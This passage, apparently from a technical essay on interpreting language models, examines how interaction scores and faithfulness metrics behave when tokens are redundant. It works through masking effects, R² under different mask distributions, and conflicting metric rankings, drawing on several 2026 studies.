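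A negative interaction can also reflect how the inputs affect the outcome. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to predict how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, and it learned a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin. Data from outside the training set confirmed that the two drugs do less together than their separate effects would suggest. The network had therefore learned something true about how the drugs work, rather than about how often researchers test them together.

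Janizek and colleagues warn that their scores describe causes within the model, and that a model trained on correlated data may have learned a misleading relationship. A scientist who takes the interactions as facts about biology could be wrong even if the scores describe the network perfectly.

### Checks for a learned dependence

A researcher who finds a negative interaction can start by repeating the calculation with log-odds, probabilities and several masks. If the interaction is negative only in probabilities, saturation is the simplest explanation. If it is negative when the mask is an end-of-text token but not when the mask is an ordinary word, the mask is probably responsible. Reporting the four outputs along with the score lets readers check for cancellation and for tokens that lower the output.

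A researcher can avoid masks by using natural texts that contain only one of the tokens, such as the many that mention Palm Coast without Florida. If the model responds to these texts much as it does to those with both names, one name really is enough. The texts will differ in other ways, so the researcher should compare ones with similar subjects and lengths, or take texts that contain both names and edit one out by hand. Natural texts can't be used for words that never occur apart, and even for "Burkina Faso" most natural examples of one word without the other are likely to be mistakes.

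These checks can support the claim that two tokens are substitutes. To connect this with their occurring together, the researcher needs to compare them with other pairs. One could match each associated pair with a control pair whose tokens have the same individual effects but occur together only as often as expected by chance. Saturation depends on the individual effects, so it should lower both pairs' interaction scores by about the same amount. The tokens in each pair should also be the same distance apart in the text, because Singhvi and colleagues found that distance has a large effect on interactions.

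Suppose the associated pairs have an average interaction of −0.60 and the control pairs −0.55. Most of the negative score would then be unrelated to the association. If the control pairs averaged −0.10 instead, saturation alone would be a poor explanation. Some of the control pairs should be synonyms like "sofa" and "couch", because collocated words may also be similar in meaning, and that similarity alone could explain the difference.

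Retraining is the most direct test, since it can change how often two tokens occur together while keeping everything else the same. But separating the tokens could give a misleading result, because it can also change what the model has to learn about each one. Suppose one model trains on labelled texts in which two invented tokens always appear together, and another trains on texts in which each appears alone with the same label. The second model has to learn that each token is enough by itself to predict the label. The first doesn't, because any of the four models of "Burkina Faso" would fit its data. Separating the tokens could therefore make the interaction more negative.

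Separating the two kinds of learning avoids this problem. One copy of a language model first trains on unlabelled text in which the invented tokens, X and Y, always appear together. Another copy trains on text in which they appear equally often but never together. Both copies then learn a classification task from labelled examples that contain X but never Y. The researcher then gives each copy texts that contain Y but not X.

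Neither copy has seen Y with a label. If Y alone still produces the label in the copy that saw the tokens together, but does so far less in the other, the first copy must have learned to treat Y as a sign of X. In the ideal case, the first copy outputs 1 with X, Y or both and 0 with neither, so its interaction is −1. The other copy ignores Y, so its interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The unlabelled text should place both tokens in similar sentences in both versions. Otherwise, the model could connect them through the surrounding words, as it might with "sofa" and "couch". The researcher should also repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

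This is practical for a small model, and a researcher could fine-tune a copy of a larger one with a few invented tokens. A positive result would show that this type of model can learn to treat tokens as redundant because they occur together. It would not prove that the same process produced the interaction between "Burkina" and "Faso" in the original model. Matched control pairs would still be the best available evidence for that.

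## Which faithfulness metric suits dependent tokens

Researchers check attribution and interaction scores with faithfulness metrics, which measure how well an explanation predicts or reflects a model's behavior. For most of them, researchers remove part of the text and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. When tokens are redundant, which explanation of a model scores best can depend on the metric.

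### What each metric rewards

In the "either suffices" model of "Burkina Faso", leave-one-out scores are 0 for both words and Shapley values are 0.5 for each. A method that finds the smallest sufficient input scores one word 1 and the other 0. Each of these explanations does well on some metrics and badly on others.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight existing metrics into three groups. Metrics in the first group test whether the scores predict changes in the output. One of them, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the predicted change and the actual one. If $R$ is a randomly chosen set of removed tokens and $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$, then

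$$\text{infidelity} = E_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Scores of 0 and 0 are perfect if the test removes one word at a time, but if it always removes both words, any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect. The R² that Kang and colleagues report for SPEX surrogates also measures prediction error, but relative to how much the output varies across masks.

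The second group of metrics removes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and gives a higher score when the output drops more. Comprehensiveness removes them all at once, while a deletion curve removes them in order and averages the drops. An explanation therefore scores higher on these metrics if it finds every copy of the evidence. For example, removing only "Burkina" leaves the output unchanged, while removing both words lowers it by 1.

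The third group of metrics keeps the highest-ranked tokens and removes the rest. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost, so lower is better. An insertion curve restores the tokens in rank order. On these metrics, one copy of a duplicated token is enough for a perfect result. If an explanation can select only a few tokens, including the second copy takes a place that another token could fill.

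The SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments used top-r removal, which resembles comprehensiveness except that a surrogate model selects the tokens. For each r, it selects the set of r tokens whose joint removal it predicts will change the output most. The best pair doesn't have to include the best single token, so a surrogate that models interactions can account for redundancy between tokens.

Any of these tests can replace removed words with likely text instead of masks. But this would restore "Faso" whenever "Burkina" remains, so scores of zero for both words would pass a one-word removal test even in the "both needed" case.

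ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an older test that Hooker and co-authors proposed in 2019, avoids giving a model unfamiliar inputs. It removes the highest-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. But if "Burkina" is removed, the new model can learn to use "Faso" instead. Accuracy would then stay the same even if the original model had used only "Burkina", and a correct explanation would look wrong. ROAR shows whether the remaining text contains the same information, which is a fact about the data rather than the original model. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it changes the model. Retraining a large language model for every explanation would also take far too much compute.

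### How the choice of masks changes R²

The R² of a surrogate depends on how often the masks separate the redundant tokens. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the masks separate A and B, half of them keeping only A and half keeping only B. The other masks keep both or neither, equally often. In "either suffices", the output is 1 unless both are masked, so its mean is $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and its variance is

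$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} = \frac{1-\varepsilon^2}{4}.$$

The two tokens play the same role, so the best additive surrogate gives them equal scores, and its prediction depends only on how many of them remain. That number has a variance of $1-\varepsilon$ and a covariance with the output of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. Each token's score is the second divided by the first, which is one half for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. The share of variance explained is

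$$R^2 = \frac{\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)/2\bigr]^2}{(1-\varepsilon)\,(1-\varepsilon^2)/4} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

R² depends on how the masks are sampled, even when the model and the scores stay the same. If each token is kept or removed with equal probability, half of the masks separate the pair and R² is 2/3. If every number of remaining tokens is equally likely, as in a Shapley computation, about a third of the masks for a long text separate the pair and R² is 3/4.

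The table also shows the R² of an explanation that gives A all the credit. Both explanations use the constant term that fits best.

| Share of masks that separate A and B | R² with scores of ½ and ½ | R² with scores of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

R² approaches 1 as separating masks become rarer, even though the scores don't improve. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the surrogate with equal scores predicts 0.51 for a text with only one of the words, but the model outputs 1. R² is still 0.98 because such texts make up only 2% of the test.

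At $\varepsilon = 0$, the test also can't distinguish good scores from bad ones, because any two scores that add up to 1 fit perfectly, such as 1 and 0, one half each, or 3 and −2. This happens when masks remove whole names or whole sentences that contain both words. The "both needed" and "either suffices" models have the same R² for every $\varepsilon$, so a high R² doesn't show which one we have.

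Adding a term for the pair raises R² to 1 and gives the correct interaction of −1, provided that some masks separate the words. Critics of interventional scoring reject the inputs these masks produce as unnatural. A researcher who uses them can at least report the surrogate's error on them alone, so that many easier cases don't hide it.

### Why no ranking wins every test

Adding a third token makes the conflict between removing and keeping tokens clearer. Suppose the output is

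$$f = \text{OR}(A, B) + 0.2\,C,$$

where OR(A, B) is 1 if at least one of A and B is present. The full text has an output of 1.2. Removing A or B alone changes nothing and removing C lowers the output by 0.2, so C is the best single token to remove. The best pair to remove is A and B, which lowers the output by 1. The best pair to keep is C with either A or B, which preserves all of the output. Because A and B are interchangeable, there are only three different rankings to compare.

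| Ranking | Drop after removing top 1 | Drop after removing top 2 | Output with only top 1 | Output with only top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

No ranking can score best on both removal tests, since C would have to rank first and also stay out of the top two. Averaging over the two sizes does not resolve the conflict. The ranking A, B, C has the highest average drop, at 0.5, while A, C, B has the highest average remaining output, at 1.1.

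Common attribution methods rank the tokens differently. The Shapley values for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which puts A and B first. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.2, which puts C first. Under uniform masks, the Shapley values explain 68% of the variance in the output and the leave-one-out scores explain only 5%. But if infidelity is computed by removing one token at a time, only the leave-one-out scores have zero error.

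A surrogate with an interaction between A and B can score best on both removal tests because its selections don't have to follow a single ranking. It would select C for one-token removal and {A, B} for two-token removal. This is a good reason to use top-r removal for interaction methods, and to be careful when comparing them with methods that only supply a ranking.

Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features and a full output of 20 to prove that such disagreements are possible. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They compare three explanations that each put a different pair of features first.

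| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when only these remain (lower is better) | Loss when these are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores better on one test. The output never falls when a feature is added, so the disagreement doesn't require a strange model. It does depend on strong redundancy, although Shanklin and colleagues don't describe it that way. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Their interaction, with the other two features present, is 20 − 18 − 19 + 1 = −16. The proof shows that the metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, but it doesn't show how often they do so for real language models.

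### Deleting tokens or replacing them

Metrics can also disagree because of how they remove tokens. Basu and Chakraborty (*ICE*, 2026) measured this with seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: classifying the sentiment of short review excerpts, classifying the sentiment of full film reviews, identifying news topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 500 examples per task, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and removed the rest, then repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size.

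The win rate is the share of random token sets that preserve the output less well than the selected tokens. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60% and anti-faithful if it is below 50%. They removed tokens either by deletion, which joins the remaining tokens, or by retrieval infill, which replaces each removed token with one from another example, after excluding tokens that would give away the answer.

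In one of their examples, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 if only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.61 if the infill turns the text into "gorgeous a seductive an". An empty text gives 0.50, so the two words preserve 79% of the effect under deletion and 39% under infill. The win rates are 92% and 68%, respectively.

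The experiments produced much larger differences. These are three of the results for attention, which scores tokens by how strongly the model attends to them.

| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, full reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gap was 44 percentage points, in the first row. For attention, changing the removal method moved 5 of 28 model-task combinations across the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points, so the choice of method often matters little, but a researcher who uses only one method can't tell when it matters.

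Retrieval infill can produce unnatural text such as "gorgeous a seductive an", although Basu and Chakraborty present it as closer to the training data than deletion. The method draws replacements without regard to the tokens that remain, so it would rarely put "Faso" after "Burkina". Their experiment therefore compares two kinds of interventional removal and does not show what would happen if likely text filled the gaps.

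In a smaller test with GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when tokens were deleted, but only 12.9% when the token for unknown words replaced them and 13.4% when padding did. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masks produce degenerate outputs in autoregressive models. A test of one small, old model can't establish that for all of them, but it gives reason to doubt that these replacement tokens are neutral.

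In the comparison with random sets under deletion, 18 of 56 English combinations of model, task and attribution method were anti-faithful. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Nine of the 18 had win rates within five points of 50%, so it is more accurate to call those nine no better than random.

Without random sets for comparison, a raw score can look good because removing almost anything harms the output. Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores with win rates in 120 tests on reasoning steps written by larger models. The results differed in 53 tests, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favorable. The cut-offs, 0.5 for raw scores and 55% for win rates, may explain some of these differences.

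Comparing an explanation with random sets of tokens can underrate it when a text repeats its evidence. Suppose any one of four tokens is enough to produce the output. A random 20% of a long text misses all four with a probability of about $0.8^4$, or 41%. An explanation that selects one of the four beats those sets and ties with the rest. Basu and Chakraborty count only strict wins, so its win rate would be about 41%, which they would call anti-faithful even though the selected token preserves the whole output. Real outputs seldom tie exactly. If small differences decided the ties at random, the win rate would be about 70% with four such tokens and 55% with ten. Win rates of up to 95% on full reviews suggest that sentiment words in those texts are not fully interchangeable.

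The result also depends on the number of tokens kept. For GPT-2 on German text, attention's win rate rose from 47% with 10% of the tokens to 67% with half of them, so the same scores can count as anti-faithful or faithful.

### Controlling how much text remains

Basu and Chakraborty gave every explanation the same number of tokens. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that two other metrics, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, don't hold that number constant. Both metrics treat a token's score as a probability. Soft-NS tests sufficiency by keeping a token with a score of 0.8 in 80% of trials and replacing its embedding with zeros in the rest. Soft-NC tests comprehensiveness by removing that token in 80% of trials. Both then compare the model's next-token probabilities with those for the original text.

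An attribution method that gives higher scores on average keeps more text in the sufficiency test. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the average number of tokens kept ranged from 8 to 80 across methods. Random scores kept the most text and came second out of eight methods on Soft-NS.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power $\alpha$, which they choose so that the average over the text's $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

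$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

The order of the tokens stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected amount of text. The repeated tests covered targets from 5% to 95% and used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency for both models, as they should, but no attribution method clearly outperformed the others.

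Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, it would fall behind three other methods without BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions on which all the values were unusually large. Random scores also beat three of the eight attribution methods for that model. The correction removes one source of unfairness, but the comprehensiveness results remain hard to interpret.

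Explanations that keep the same amount of text on average can differ in which tokens they keep together. Suppose either token A or token B is enough to preserve the output, and an explanation keeps an average of one of them. If it always keeps A and never B, it preserves the output every time. If it keeps each independently with a probability of one half, it preserves the output in 75% of trials. When the same probabilities determine removal instead, the first explanation never removes both tokens, so the output never changes. The second removes both, and changes the output, in 25% of trials. Sufficiency therefore favors concentrating credit on one token, and comprehensiveness favors spreading it across both. Huang and Chan similarly interpret high sufficiency at low targets as compact evidence and high comprehensiveness as broad coverage.

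### Testing the output that the scores explain

Generated text adds another kind of dependence, because a model's earlier words become part of its input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that researchers should specify five things before they interpret a score:

- the quantity read from the model, such as a logit or probability
- what stays fixed
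- which output the scores explain
- how the model generates text
- which features can receive credit

A faithfulness test should remove only the features that can receive credit, keep the fixed parts of the input in place, and measure the same quantity that the scores explain.

Nguyen tested this with 120 questions on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. He used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as the input moves gradually from a baseline to the actual text. When every token could receive credit, the words the model had already generated received 29% and the question 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such scores that the prompt mattered little, an error he calls the self-attribution fallacy.

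He then held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. Scoring the probability of a token instead of its log-probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. Two explanations can therefore disagree because they measure different things, and a test designed for one may be unfair to the other.

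Holding the answer's earlier words fixed can also hide redundancy. If a model copies a name from the prompt into its first sentence, it can copy the name from there into its second. Removing the name from the prompt may then have little effect on the second sentence. Scoring the whole answer would include the effect of the removal on the first sentence.

Nguyen also compared a removal test with completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. The scores often failed completeness by a wide margin, yet their rankings beat random ones for 91% of generated tokens when the test deleted high-ranked inputs and for 78% when it inserted them. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with performance on these tests (−0.26 and −0.22). Scores that don't add up can therefore still rank inputs usefully. But beating random rankings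 is a weak test, and it doesn't show that the method divided credit correctly between redundant tokens.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from Guide Labs, sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of every permitted intervention to within a chosen tolerance. The second, validity, limits the permitted interventions to those that the model's training covered.

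For redundant tokens, agreement depends on which interventions we allow. If we may mask only one word at a time in "either suffices", scores of 0 and 0 predict every result exactly. If we may also mask both, adding up single-word scores gives a maximum error of at least 1/3. Scores of 1/3 each achieve this minimum, because they predict a drop of 1/3 for each word, where the actual drop is 0, and 2/3 for the pair, where it is 1. Adding a separate term for the pair makes every prediction exact.

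A test may mask one of the words and keep the other only if the resulting input is valid. Masked diffusion training produces such inputs, in a third of cases if the masking probability varies uniformly, so a test could use the same masks. If either word is enough to produce the output, the best additive surrogate would then have an R² of 3/4. Ordinary autoregressive training offers no comparable standard for choosing masks.

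The paper defines input attribution as a leave-one-out score but computes it with Integrated Gradients. In the usual form of that method, all the tokens move away from the baseline together, and their scores add up to the total change in the model's output. If two redundant words produce that change, they can't both score zero, although the leave-one-out definition gives both zero. A researcher would need to decide which quantity the scores should match before testing how well they match it.

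### Matching the metric to the question

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because they test different claims, not because of measurement errors. A list of important tokens could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Which claim matters depends on how people will use the explanation.

They illustrate this with credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and credit checks. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more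 than correcting either listed factor.

Leave-one-out scores would serve this applicant better. They fail for another applicant, whose penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting only one factor leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. Reporting the effect of correcting the two factors together would help.

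The same reasoning suggests a different test for each common question about a prompt.

| Question | Suitable test | Problem with redundant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would removing this token change the output? | Remove it alone | A zero doesn't mean the model ignored it |
| Has the explanation found everything the output depends on? | Comprehensiveness or top-r removal, compared with random sets | One missed copy can hide the effect |
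| What is the shortest text that preserves the output? | Sufficiency or insertion | The test doesn't reward finding other copies |
| How does the model respond when different parts are missing? | R² on new random masks | The result depends on how often masks separate the tokens |
| What does a token add that the rest of the text doesn't imply? | Removal with likely infilled text | The test can't show which copy the model used |
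| Does the remaining data contain the same information? | Retraining after removal | The results describe a new model |

For debugging one fixed language model, R² on random masks is probably the best general test of redundancy, if the masks hide some of the suspected tokens and keep others often enough, and if the surrogate includes their interaction. Random masks seldom hide every copy, so removal of the whole group should also be tested. Repeating both tests with at least two different replacements for the removed tokens would show whether the conclusion depends on the removal method.

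The 2026 experiments support this advice only indirectly, because none of them varied the dependence among inputs. Basu and Chakraborty changed the removal method, Huang and Chan changed how much text remained, and Nguyen changed the quantity read from the model, the text held fixed, and the features that could receive credit. Shanklin and colleagues give a proof and a case study. A direct test would keep one model and explanation fixed and change only the share of masks that separate two tokens. Another would plant rules for invented tokens and vary how often those tokens occur together.

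Even those experiments would not settle the case where two tokens never appear apart in ordinary text. The result would still depend on the stand-in, and no existing metric can determine which stand-in is right.
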